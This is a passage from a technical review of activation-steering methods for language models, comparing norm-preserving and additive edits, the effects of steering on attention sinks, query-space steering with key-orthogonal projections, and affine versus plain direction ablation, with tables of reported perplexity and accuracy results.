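Selective Steering also skips many layers, steering only those where the mean hidden states of the two prompt sets have components of opposite sign along the steering direction. Dang and Ngo tested it on eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the output's perplexity stayed at or below their threshold of 2.0 at every angle. Rotating activations to a target angle at every layer often raised perplexity above the threshold, especially in small models. The table gives the share of four-word sequences in the output that were repeats,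 averaged over all angles for the two rotation methods.

| Model | Turn to an angle, all layers | Selective Steering | Direction ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.002 |

Selective Steering also preserved capabilities. On a 100-question mathematics test, Qwen2.5-3B scored 88 percent both without steering and with Selective Steering, but 0 percent when steered to a target angle at every layer.

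The norm can't explain these large improvements, since both formulas preserve it. Direction ablation shortens any state that has a component along the direction, yet it produced no more repetition than Selective Steering, though it is also a milder edit. Dang and Ngo compared the two formulas at the same layers, but they measured only changes in behaviour, not text quality. They also used the same angle for both, which makes the edits different, because turning a state by 200 degrees rarely leaves it at 200 degrees. They report that steering all layers causes repetition and spikes in perplexity even with their own formula. The better text therefore most likely comes from the choice of layers.

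### Why length matters although normalization discards it

Two hidden states that differ only in length look identical to the next block, but they don't stay alike once the block adds its output to the residual stream. Let h be a steered state, βh the same state made β times as long, and u the block's output, which is the same for both. The new states are h + u and

βh + u = β (h + u/β)

After the block adds its output u, a state h that was lengthened by a factor β points in the direction of h + u/β. Lengthening the state by 20 percent therefore has the same effect on its final direction as shrinking the block's output by 17 percent. For example, an output of length 30 at a right angle to the state turns a state of norm 100 by 16.7 degrees and one of norm 120 by 14 degrees. The next block then receives different inputs in the two cases, and the difference can grow in later blocks.

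Preserving the norm also shrinks the activation's original content, which plain addition leaves at full size. Suppose a hidden state starts at a right angle to s and the target cosine is 0.7. Addition reaches the target by lengthening the state by a factor of 1 / √(1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.4. Spherical steering reaches the same direction by shrinking the original content to 71 percent of its size. Later blocks still write outputs of about the usual size, so these outputs are larger relative to what was already in the stream than they would be after addition.

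### Comparing methods at the same angle

To separate the effects of angle and norm, Aparin and Gaintseva compared six methods in one framework.

| Method | What it does | Keeps the norm | Same cosine at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | adds αs with one α for all tokens | no | no |
| Renormalized addition | adds αs, then restores the norm | yes | no |
| Matched addition | adds αs with α chosen for each token | no | yes |
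| Spherical steering | turns to cosine γ | yes | yes |
| Fixed-angle rotation | turns towards s by the same angle | yes | no |
| Scaled spherical steering | turns to cosine γ, then multiplies the norm by β | only if β = 1 | yes |

Aparin and Gaintseva used Llama-3.1-8B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Gemma-2-9B. The four datasets covered truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and toxicity (CivilComments). For each model and dataset, they computed the steering direction as a difference of means over 256 pairs of examples and scaled it to length one. They added it to the residual stream at 75 percent of the model's depth, at every token position.

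Aparin and Gaintseva used target cosines of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For methods that apply a single strength to all tokens, they searched for the strength at which the average cosine matched the target. To measure damage, they computed perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

#### Is the concept in the direction?

To find where the concept information lies, they first trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the raw hidden state, the hidden state scaled to length one, and the norm alone. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy on the raw and scaled states differed by less than one percentage point. In Llama-3.1-70B on TruthfulQA, it was 86.0 percent for the raw states and 85.5 percent for the scaled ones. Probes on the norm alone scored between 45 and 58 percent, where chance is about 50.

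The match between raw and normalized probes is weak evidence in the Llama and Qwen models because their norms barely varied. At the last prompt token, the standard deviation of the norm was only 6 to 9 percent of its mean, so normalizing divided all states by nearly the same number, which has little effect on a classifier. Gemma is a better test because its norms varied by 53 percent on average, and by as much as 88 percent on scientific papers. The two probes agreed in Gemma too, but they were weak, with 58 percent accuracy on TruthfulQA and 75 percent at best. The poor results from the norm alone are stronger evidence that these concepts are encoded in the activation's direction.

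#### Does extra length help?

For any given hidden state, matched addition and spherical steering produce the same direction and differ only in norm. They performed similarly at low target cosines, but at high target cosines matched addition led to much lower perplexity and preserved more MMLU accuracy. Their effects on the target behaviour at high cosines were similar on average.

Scaled spherical steering tests the effect of the norm more directly, because the experimenter can set the norm to any value while keeping the angle fixed. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over models and datasets.

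| Target cosine | 0.9 × norm | Original norm | 1.1 × norm | 1.2 × norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At a target cosine of 0.7, increasing the norm by 20 percent cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8. The norm hardly affected the target behaviour. At each cosine, the gains under the four norms were within 2.5 percentage points of one another.

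The factor of 1.8 comes from a cosine of 0.7, a setting that nobody would use. Perplexity there was 83.5 times its normal value, so the model was no longer producing usable text, and the steering also worked less well. With the original norm, the average gain on the target behaviour was 6.0 points at a cosine of 0.3, 6.7 at 0.5 and only 3.5 at 0.7. At 0.3, which gives most of the benefit for the least damage, the choice of norm changed perplexity by a few percent at most. Extra length made a larger difference at 0.5, but perplexity was still more than six times normal.

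Another comparison in the same study fits less well with the idea that length stabilizes the text. Plain and renormalized addition also differ only in norm, yet their results stayed close at all strengths. Fixed-angle rotation and renormalized addition both preserve the norm, but rotation had much higher perplexity at high strengths. How the change in direction is distributed across tokens therefore matters at least as much as the norm, and it may determine whether extra length helps.

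Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm reflects how much a token's hidden state can represent, so a strongly steered concept crowds out other information unless the state grows. But the next block receives the same input either way, so the extra length can only reduce the influence of what later blocks add. A plausible reason the extra length lowers perplexity is that blocks with a badly distorted input produce distorted outputs, and a longer state dilutes them. Nobody has yet tested this by measuring those outputs.

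The study also does not establish which norm is best. At high cosines, the largest norm it tried, 1.2, was best, so the optimum may be higher. Aparin and Gaintseva used one random seed, two data splits and one layer per model. Steering at an earlier layer would leave more blocks to act on the steered state. They report that 1.2 was best in all 70 cases at a cosine of 0.7, but seven models, four datasets and two splits make only 56 cases.

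### Limiting the damage to other features

Spherical steering takes the shortest path to the target cosine, but many other hidden states have the same norm and the same cosine. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the one that disturbs other features least. Their method, COAST, works with vectors scaled to length one and restores the original norm afterwards. It chooses the steered state x that minimizes

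(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

among all x of length one whose cosine with s is γ. Σ is the average of hhᵀ over a sample of ordinary activations, so a change costs more in directions where activations are usually large. If every direction costs the same, the solution is spherical steering. Otherwise COAST starts from the spherical solution and moves in small steps that reduce the cost while keeping the norm and the cosine fixed.

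For example, let s be the first of three coordinates, let h = (0, 0.71, 0.71) and let the target cosine be 0.6. Spherical steering gives (0.6, 0.57, 0.57), shrinking the other two coordinates equally. If changes to the second coordinate are weighted ten times as heavily as changes to the third, COAST gives about (0.6, 0.67, 0.44). This reduces the weighted squared change in those two coordinates from 0.22 to 0.09, even though the state moves further overall.

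COAST's gain over spherical steering was small. Nguyen and colleagues averaged results over a range of steering strengths in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. COAST lowered perplexity from 6.60 to 6.53 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.67 to 5.56 in Llama-3.2-3B, with almost no change in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B. Average accuracy on six short benchmarks rose in two models and fell in the other two, by at most 0.33 points. The extra computation slowed generation by less than 1.5 percent compared with spherical steering.

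They also report that their measure of collateral damage predicts lost accuracy, with correlations below −0.9 on all six benchmarks. The evidence comes from runs of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, at different steering strengths. Stronger steering increases the measured damage and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure that grows with strength would show a similar correlation with accuracy.

Aparin and Gaintseva's results suggest why there is little to gain from leaving the shortest path, which was already close to the best in nearly every case they tested. When they moved hidden states off this path while keeping the norm and the cosine fixed, perplexity rose by about 5 percent for a deviation of 0.1 radians and by about 22 percent for 0.2. Deviations along the directions in which activations vary most did the most harm, which supports penalizing them, as COAST does.

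Outlier dimensions are also a problem for the weighting. In a model where one direction holds nearly all the squared length of the activations, weighting by Σ mostly limits changes along that direction and barely limits changes along the others. That may be useful if the model depends on the direction, but it does little for the many smaller features that the method is meant to protect.

### A reasonable default

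For edits to the residual stream, the evidence favours choosing the angle and letting the norm change, as matched addition does. At a target cosine of 0.3, matched addition lengthens a state that starts at a right angle to s by only 5 percent, so restoring the norm would make little difference. At higher targets, restoring the norm is more likely to hurt than help. For edits to the normalized copy, keeping the norm is safer, because changing the length there directly changes the strength of the block's input.

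Using a single target cosine for all tokens has a drawback, which spherical steering shares. If a token already has a cosine of 0.5 with the steering direction and the target is 0.3, both methods weaken the concept at that token. Unless the experimenter wants this, they should steer only tokens whose cosine is below the target, much as the adaptive variant of Angular Steering rotates only some states.

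Fitting the coefficient to each token matters most when activation norms vary between tokens. Among generated tokens, the norm varied by 11 to 16 percent in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, so a single coefficient suited to the layer already gives similar steering strengths relative to the norm. The norm varied by 21 percent in Gemma-2-9B and by 90 percent in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where a single coefficient would rotate some tokens' activations far more than others.

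## What happens to attention sinks when a model is steered?

Steering every token position also changes the sink token's hidden state. Even if only the other tokens are steered, their queries and keys change, and these help determine how much attention the sink receives.

### The same edit on a sink token and an ordinary token

The table compares a sink of norm 1,486, the norm of the starting token in LLaMA2-13B, with an ordinary token of norm 50. The angles are calculated, not measured, and assume that the added vector is at a right angle to the hidden state.

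| Edit | Turn of the sink | Turn of the ordinary token |
|---|---|---|
| Add a vector of length 10 | 0.4° | 11.3° |
| Add a vector of 20 percent of the token's norm | 11.3° | 11.3° |
| Ablate a direction with no entry in the massive coordinates | about 0° | 5.7° if the cosine is 0.1 |
| Ablate a direction with an entry of 0.3 in coordinate 2100 | 14.8° | 5.7° if the cosine is 0.1 |

The fixed addition barely changes the sink. The proportional addition changes it by a vector of length 297, about thirty times as long as the one added to the ordinary token.

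Ablation removes the part of the massive entries that lies along the direction. In the last row, the sink's component along the direction is 0.3 × 1,264 ≈ 379. Ablation lowers the massive entry by 0.3 × 379 ≈ 114, to 1,150. It also subtracts a vector of length about 362 (379 times the rest of the direction) from the other coordinates, so a token that carried almost no content now contains a large negative amount of the concept.

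These changes matter because a sink's value vector is normally close to zero, which keeps a head that attends to it switched off. Adding a steering vector that turns a token by an angle θ changes the token's value to

value′ = cos θ · value + sin θ · valueₛ

where valueₛ is what the head would compute from the steering vector alone, scaled to the normal input length. Take a head that gives 90 percent of its attention to the sink and 10 percent to ordinary tokens. With the fixed addition, its output contains 0.9 × 0.007 + 0.1 × 0.196 ≈ 0.026 times valueₛ. With the proportional addition it contains 0.196 times valueₛ, between seven and eight times as much. Proportional steering can therefore partly switch on heads that the sink had switched off.

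### What damage to a sink costs

The clearest evidence that a model can depend on its sink comes from an intervention much more drastic than steering. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, then ran the remaining layers as usual. In LLaMA2-7B, changing these four or fewer numbers raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to a value too large to represent, and lowered average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks from 69 to 37 percent. In LLaMA2-13B, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm.

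Fixing the massive activations at their average values instead left LLaMA2-7B's perplexity at 5.47 and changed its accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. The model depends on these entries being present, but not on their exact values.

This second result also gives a rough idea of how much change a sink tolerates. The largest entry in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so fixing it at the average typically changes it by roughly that standard deviation. A steering vector of length 10 is far smaller. But this comparison covers only the massive coordinates, and a steering vector mostly changes the others.

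Owen and colleagues repeated both tests on more models, with the BOS token in place. Fixing the values at their averages again did almost no harm, but the harm from zeroing them varied greatly.

| Model | Original perplexity | Perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 |
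| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B also hardly changed. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since zeroing did serious damage in Gemma-3-4B but little in the 1B and 12B versions. Owen and colleagues found only a weak tendency for the damage to be worse where the values rise abruptly, stay constant and then fall abruptly.

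A model may still need its sink even if removing the massive activations causes only a small loss. In Falcon-2-11B, these activations build up in several steps, so later layers may restore what the experimenter removed at the first step.

Much smaller changes to a massive activation also change the attention pattern. In GPT-2 small, the largest entry at the BOS token is in coordinate 447. Raising it slightly after normalization increased attention to the BOS token in 99.9 percent of the combinations of head and position from layer 4 to layer 11. Lowering it had the opposite effect. GPT-2 also predicts text about as well after zeroing as before, so a shift in attention to the sink does not by itself indicate damage. If the experimenter had instead made the same change in the residual stream, normalization would have absorbed much of it.

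*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) deliberately changes what the sink carries. At one layer, while the model processes the prompt, the method lets the BOS token attend to the whole prompt instead of only to itself. The token then receives a weighted average of the prompt's value vectors, and later tokens can attend to this summary. The paper reports that the BOS token becomes less dominant as a sink and that attention moves towards tokens with content.

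In four vision-language models, average accuracy with steering was 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than with ordinary step-by-step prompting, a gain of roughly one standard deviation. In the same comparison, SinkTrack, an earlier method that injects features of the context into the sink at every fifth layer, had an average accuracy between 2.6 points below and 1.2 points above step-by-step prompting.

Writing new content into a sink is therefore much less risky than deleting its massive activations. However, these results come from methods designed to add useful information about the prompt to the sink, so they are weaker evidence about steering vectors, which add the same content regardless of the prompt.

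### How a sink can lose attention without changing

Even a fixed addition, which barely turns the sink token, can change the sink's share of attention through the keys of the other tokens. Keys respond to steering in the same way as values. If the addition turns token j by θⱼ, the score that token i gives it becomes

score′ᵢⱼ = cos θⱼ · scoreᵢⱼ + sin θⱼ · scoreᵢₛ

where scoreᵢₛ is the score that token i would give to the key of the steering vector alone. For the moment, this leaves the query of token i unchanged.

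With the fixed addition of 10, sin θ is 0.196 at ordinary tokens and 0.007 at the sink. If scoreᵢₛ is 5, the second term raises the scores of ordinary tokens by 0.98 and the sink's score by only 0.03. After softmax, this difference of 0.95 multiplies the attention on ordinary tokens, relative to the sink, by e^0.95 ≈ 2.6. A sink that had 80 percent of the attention would drop to about 61 percent. If scoreᵢₛ were −5, its share would rise to about 91 percent.

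With the proportional addition, sin θ is the same at every token, so the second term adds the same amount to all scores and doesn't change the softmax output. The sink's share of attention therefore stays nearly constant, but the steering vector becomes part of its value. A fixed addition leaves the sink's content alone but can change its share of attention.

This calculation leaves out position. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. The added term therefore differs somewhat from token to token, so the cancellation is only approximate.

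### How steered queries redirect attention

Steering also changes the queries, and Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this effect in isolation. They used query-space steering, which adds a vector r to the queries inside each attention head and leaves keys and values alone. With steering strength λ, the scores become

score′ᵢⱼ = scoreᵢⱼ + λ (r · keyⱼ) / √(head dimension)

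A shift that is equal for all keys has no effect, so only differences between keys count. Relative to token k, the attention weight of token j changes by the factor

exp(λ r · (keyⱼ − keyₖ) / √(head dimension))

Suppose a head gives 70 percent of its attention to the sink, 20 percent to a relevant number and 10 percent to the rest of the text. Steering leaves the sink's score unchanged, lowers the number's score by 1 and raises the scores for the rest of the text by 1. After the softmax, the shares are 67, 7 and 26 percent. The number's share falls by about two thirds even though the sink's share barely changes.

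In models where the sink's key is almost the same for every text, r · key is also nearly constant for the sink. An experimenter could therefore compute how a steering vector would change the sink's score in each head before generating any text. The change in the sink's share of attention also depends on the other keys in the prompt.

Luo and colleagues define an attention head's focus set as the fewest tokens that together hold 80 percent of its attention. In prompts of about 250 tokens, the focus set contained fewer than 30. Steering often moved attention from the focus set to the remaining tokens. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a vector for power-seeking reduced the focus set's share of attention by at least 10 percentage points in 31 percent of the combinations of head and generation step.

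Preventing every shift in attention is no solution, because query-space steering has no other way to act. When Luo and colleagues removed from the steering vector the directions that held just 20 percent of the variance of the keys, most of the steering effect disappeared. Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), is more selective:

1. For each head, collect the differences between the keys of focus tokens and the keys of other tokens on about 4,000 ordinary prompts.
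2. Find the few directions that account for 90 percent of the squared length of these differences.
3. Remove those directions from the steering vector, but only in the 20 percent of heads where the vector would disturb the focus set most.

Attention can still move within the focus set, and within the rest of the text. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Measure | No steering | Query-space steering | SKOP |
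|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness score | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Power-seeking score, from 1 to 4 | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Average of four capability tests | 59.6 | 26.6 | 55.5 |
| Retrieval accuracy at 4,000 tokens | 99.8% | 89.1% | 95.0% |
| Retrieval accuracy at 16,000 tokens | 97.8% | 72.6% | 88.2% |

In the retrieval test, the model had to find a planted fact in a long text while being steered to put its answer in quotation marks. Longer texts also weakened the steering. At 16,000 tokens, the model used quotation marks in 36.4 percent of answers with ordinary query-space steering and 71.6 percent with SKOP. The test covered one model and one formatting instruction.

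The errors on word problems fit the explanation well. With power-seeking steering, the model wrongly answered that necessary information was missing in 11 of 100 problems. For example, it answered that the price of a pizza was unknown when the question gave it as 15 dollars. With SKOP, it made this kind of error once.

SKOP also shortens the steering vector slightly, which could reduce damage by itself. To check this, Luo and colleagues shrank the original vectors to the same lengths in the same heads. Average accuracy on two capability tests was 36.4 percent with the shrunken vectors, 62.6 percent with SKOP and 72.9 percent without steering. Most of SKOP's benefit therefore comes from which directions it removes.

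The damage is large partly because the steering was strong. Luo and colleagues chose the strength that gave the best steering score on each task, without regard to capability, and reused it for the capability tests. SKOP kept its advantage when they varied the strength.

### Does SKOP protect sinks or content?

Luo and colleagues don't separate sinks from content tokens in the focus set, and their definition almost always includes a token that receives most of a head's attention. Barbero and colleagues found that nearly half the heads in Llama 3.1 8B give the first token more than 80 percent of their attention. In those heads, the focus set would often be the BOS token alone, and SKOP would mainly keep the sink's share of attention stable.

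Some of the "lost focus" could therefore be attention that left a sink. But the missing pizza price suggests lost content, because the BOS token holds no information about prices. Remeasuring the focus set without the BOS token would show how much each effect contributes.

### Why attention can cause the damage but not the steering effect

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested whether ordinary steering works mainly by shifting attention. They steered refusal in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters by adding a vector to the residual stream. For each generated token, they first ran the model without steering and stored all the attention weights. They then ran it with steering, but with the stored weights in place of its own. The steering effect shrank by only 8.83 percent on average.

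Freezing the value vectors instead shrank the effect by 64 percent. Removing only the steering vector's direct contribution to the values reduced it by 47 percent, and removing its direct contribution to the MLP blocks reduced it by 45 percent. These figures come from separate tests and don't add up to a total.

Each head multiplies the steering vector by the same matrices for every text, so the steering vector always adds the same vector to the value information the head passes on, apart from a scale factor due to normalization. It matters little which tokens the head attends to, as long as they carry the steering vector.

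Sink tokens are an exception when the experimenter adds a fixed vector, because they reduce how much of it attention heads pass on through their values. In the earlier example, the head with 90 percent of its attention on the sink passed on only about 13 percent as much of the steering vector as a head that attended only to ordinary tokens.

The two studies can both be right, because they edited different activations and measured different outcomes. Luo and colleagues changed only the queries, so any effect had to pass through the attention weights. Cheng and colleagues changed the residual stream, where the vector also reaches the values and the MLP blocks. Cheng and colleagues measured whether steering succeeded, not whether the model could still solve problems or find facts in a long text. Shifts in attention may contribute little to refusal but still cause much of the lost capability.

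If this explanation is right, steering the residual stream while freezing the attention weights should mostly preserve the change in behaviour and restore some of the lost capability. It is uncertain whether this holds beyond refusal, the only behaviour Cheng and colleagues studied. Refusal may also be unusually easy to produce without shifting attention, because it doesn't require the model to look up details in the prompt.

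### Which positions to exempt

To leave the sinks alone, an experimenter first has to find them. The BOS token is usually in the first position, but the two are separate causes of sinks. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) moved the BOS token to position 16 in 100 passages of 64 tokens, then computed the sink rate at the first position and at position 16, with the usual threshold of 0.3.

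| Model | First position, BOS moved | BOS token at position 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 17% | 64% |

Both Llama models formed sinks in two places at once. In Mistral, the sink mostly followed the BOS token, and without that token only 3 percent of heads had a sink at the first position. If a prompt contains a second BOS token by mistake, for example because both the chat template and the tokenizer insert one, exempting only the first position from the edit could leave another sink exposed.

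Kiya and colleagues also forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer. The sink rate at that position rose from 0.1 to 74 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0 to 51 percent in Qwen2-7B. The effect was much weaker in Mistral. In a separate test, they fed the models long runs of one repeated token without a BOS token. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position in the run. A prompt that opens with a row of identical symbols may therefore have several sinks.

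Massive activations also commonly occur at delimiters, but only in some models. According to Sun, Chen and colleagues, MPT and GPT-2, like LLaMA2-13B, have them only at the starting token. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, as in Mixtral-8x7B, delimiters and words with little meaning can have them too.

Steering only the generated tokens requires no special rule to exclude the BOS token, because the model has already computed that token's keys and values. Steering can still affect delimiters that act as sinks. If a prompt to LLaMA2-7B contains no period or newline, the first one the model generates becomes a sink, and steering will reach it.

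The norm filter that keeps sink tokens out of a steering vector also works here, if the experimenter applies it to an unsteered run of the prompt. The sink rate at each position is a useful check except on very short texts, where an ordinary token can easily exceed the 0.3 threshold because there are only a few tokens to attend to.

Exempting the sink from steering makes almost no difference under a fixed addition, which turns the sink by only 0.4 degrees. With a proportional addition or an ablation that overlaps the massive coordinates, the exemption prevents a large change to the sink's value vector. But under a proportional addition, it also means that the steering vector raises or lowers the scores of ordinary tokens and not the sink's, so the sink's share of attention can change just as it does under a fixed addition. No exemption prevents the shifts caused by steered queries.

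### Steering through a single token

Another option is to edit very few tokens. Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested Prefix Steering in *One Token Can Be Enough*. This method edits one or a few tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt, and the model generates the rest of the answer without edits. Editing only the last prompt token avoids the BOS token and other usual sinks.

The experiments covered one-token and five-token interventions in two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks involved safety, sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem. These short interventions often kept much of the behavioural effect of steering every generated token, with less loss of general capability. In some settings, steering every token still gave stronger control. Ordinary prompting also worked well on sentiment, politeness and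 one of the answer formats.

A brief edit could change even the format of a final answer that came after a long stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu don't yet know how the effect lasts. Later tokens may keep attending to the edited token's altered state, or the first generated words may influence the rest of the text, as when an answer that opens with "Sorry" continues as a refusal.

They also derived how much stronger a single edit has to be to replace many weak ones. If an experimenter adds λr at a set of positions S, the matching strength at one position j is

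β = λ · (attention to all positions in S) / (attention to position j)

Suppose we steer 128 tokens at a strength of 0.1. Together they receive 20 percent of a head's attention, and the last prompt token receives 2 percent. The matching strength for the last prompt token is 0.1 × 20 / 2 = 1. In OLMo 3 7B, the strength predicted by this formula matched the original attention output more closely than the other strengths tested. The formula is most accurate when the steering vector hardly changes the attention scores, and it doesn't identify the best strength for controlling behaviour.

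By the same formula, a strong edit at a sink would be risky, because a token that receives 80 percent of a head's attention would need only a fortieth of the strength required at a token that receives 2 percent for the same effect. But the derivation leaves out normalization. With normalization, changing the direction of a sink with a norm of 1,486 takes a vector about thirty times larger than for a token with a norm of 50. The two effects roughly cancel in this example if the edit adds a vector of fixed size to the residual stream, but an edit proportional to the token's norm keeps the sink's full influence.

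Prefix Steering also leaves the queries of nearly all generated tokens unedited. These tokens can still attend to the altered token, but no steering vector pushes their attention away from the prompt. If Luo and colleagues' account also applies to the residual stream, this would help explain why short interventions preserve capability. Zhu and Zhu's comparisons don't isolate this cause, because stopping early also reduces every other effect of steering.

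## Why does ablating a direction sometimes do too little and sometimes wreck the text?

Ablating a direction can also fail at ordinary tokens, even if the sink tokens stay intact. Setting a component to zero removes a behaviour cleanly only if that component is zero in texts without the behaviour, and it usually isn't.

### Where zero lies

Suppose an experimenter wants to remove a cheerful tone by ablating u, the direction from the mean hidden state of neutral texts to that of cheerful ones. All these hidden states contain a common mode of length 100, whose cosine with u is 0.3, so it gives every text a component of 30 along u. If the two tones differ by 5, neutral texts average 30 and cheerful ones 35. Ablation removes the whole component from both, although subtracting 5 from the cheerful texts would have been enough. It turns a typical neutral hidden state by 17 degrees, while the tones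 differ by less than 3 degrees.

A component of zero is also below the component's average value on neutral text, by six times the tone difference. The model may never have produced such a state in training, so there is no reason to expect the resulting text to be especially neutral.

The outcome depends on where zero falls relative to the two averages:

| Average component, neutral and cheerful | Change to neutral texts | Change to cheerful texts | Outcome |
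|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 0 | −5 | as intended |
| −3 and 2 | +3 | −2 | too little removed, and neutral texts shift towards cheerful |
| 30 and 35 | −30 | −35 | far too much removed from both |
| −30 and −25 | +30 | +25 | both end up far beyond cheerful |

In every row, ablation erases the difference between the tones along u. The rows differ only in where it leaves the texts.

The common mode can also dominate a steering vector built without a negative set, and centring helps in that case. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope et al., 2023) averaged GPT-2 XL's hidden states over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then looked up the words that best matched each average. All three averages gave the same five words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "fateful". Subtracting the mean over general training text gave "enchanted"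 and "magical" for fantasy, and "victorious" and "cheering" for sports.

Subtracting the mean also improved vectors for simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15 of GPT-J-6B, average accuracy rose from 29.2 to 45.7 percent. Accuracy did not improve at every layer, and the size of the common mode did not seem to predict where it did.

### Choosing another reference point

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, replace zero with a reference point taken from data. Let μ₀ be the mean hidden state without the behaviour, μ₁ the mean with it, r = μ₁ − μ₀ and u = r/‖r‖. Their edit, affine concept editing, is

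h′ = h − (h·u)u + (μ₀·u)u + αr

The first two terms are plain ablation. The third restores the component that text without the behaviour has on average, and the last adds a chosen amount of the behaviour. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant is the restored component. *Representation Surgery* (2024) studies affine steering functions more generally and reports that they worked in all its tests.

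In the tone example, setting α = 0 leaves neutral texts at 30 on average and moves cheerful ones from 35 to 30. With α = 1, both end at 35. Simply adding r would move neutral texts to 35 and cheerful ones to 40, so the result would still depend on the prompt.

Marshall and colleagues reject the origin as a default because most behaviours have a typical level other than "none" and typical activations lie far from the origin. They derive the formula from two requirements. The edited states must have the same average component as examples without the behaviour when α = 0, which fixes the constant, and as examples with the behaviour when α = 1, which fixes the length of r.

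Using the mean activation on ordinary text as the reference point leaves activations on such text unchanged on average. Any other reference point would erase the difference between the groups equally well, but it would shift those activations. Only the mean's component along u matters, so the experimenter needs to store just one number per direction.

Plain ablation failed most clearly in Hermes Eagle, a model from the RWKV v5 family of recurrent networks, which carry information through a text in a running state instead of using attention. After plain ablation, the model produced strings of digits and word fragments, while the affine edit gave coherent text. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that ablation alone was too strong an intervention in this model, unlike in Llama 2.

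That comparison rests on example outputs, with no count of how often the text broke down. The affine edit also gave imperfect control. In Llama 3 8B, it worked best at α = −0.5 and 1.5, although 0 and 1 should have been enough.

### What ablation does after the last block

An ablation in the middle of a network changes what many later blocks compute, so its effect is hard to calculate. *Centered Ablation* avoids this by editing the residual stream after the last block, where only the final normalization and the output matrix remain. There, ablation has the same effect as multiplying a fixed list of numbers by a cosine and adding the result to the scores of the possible next tokens.

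Let c be the cosine between h and u, and let f be the list of scores that the output matrix gives to u after the gains. Ablation subtracts c‖h‖u from the hidden state. Normalization divides this by ‖h‖/√d, which leaves √d·c·u, and the output matrix turns it into √d·c·f. The new scores are therefore

τ · (old scores − √d · c · f), where τ = 1/√(1 − c²)

The factor τ appears because ablation shortens the hidden state and normalization then divides by the new length. It multiplies all scores equally, so it doesn't change which token scores highest.

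The list f, which the paper calls the footprint, determines which tokens gain or lose, and the cosine c determines how strongly. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, √d is 64. If "delighted" has a footprint of 0.1, ablating the cheerful direction lowers its score by 1.9 in neutral text, where c is 0.3 (64 × 0.1 × 0.3), and by 2.2 in cheerful text, where c is 0.34. Removing only the difference in tone would lower the score by about 0.3 in cheerful text and leave it unchanged in neutral text. A weaker ablation is no more selective, because it shrinks both changes in the same proportion.

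The paper tested the formula on eight instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The formula correctly predicted the first token after ablation for 96.1 percent of prompts overall, but only 82.1 percent for Gemma-2-9B. The paper links this shortfall to how Gemma's answers continue after the first token. But later tokens can't explain errors in predicting the first one, so numerical precision or a difference in implementation seems a likelier cause.

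### Overlap with the common mode

The size of the edit on ordinary text depends on the overlap, the absolute cosine between u and the common mode of ordinary hidden states. If those states lie close to the common mode, their average cosine with u is close to the overlap. The overlap was between 0.02 and 0.13 in the four Qwen models and between 0.32 and 0.47 in the Llama and Gemma models.

Outlier dimensions don't explain these differences. Ten coordinates hold a larger share of the mean vector in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama-3.1-8B, but the overlap is lower in Qwen (0.04) than in Llama (0.33).

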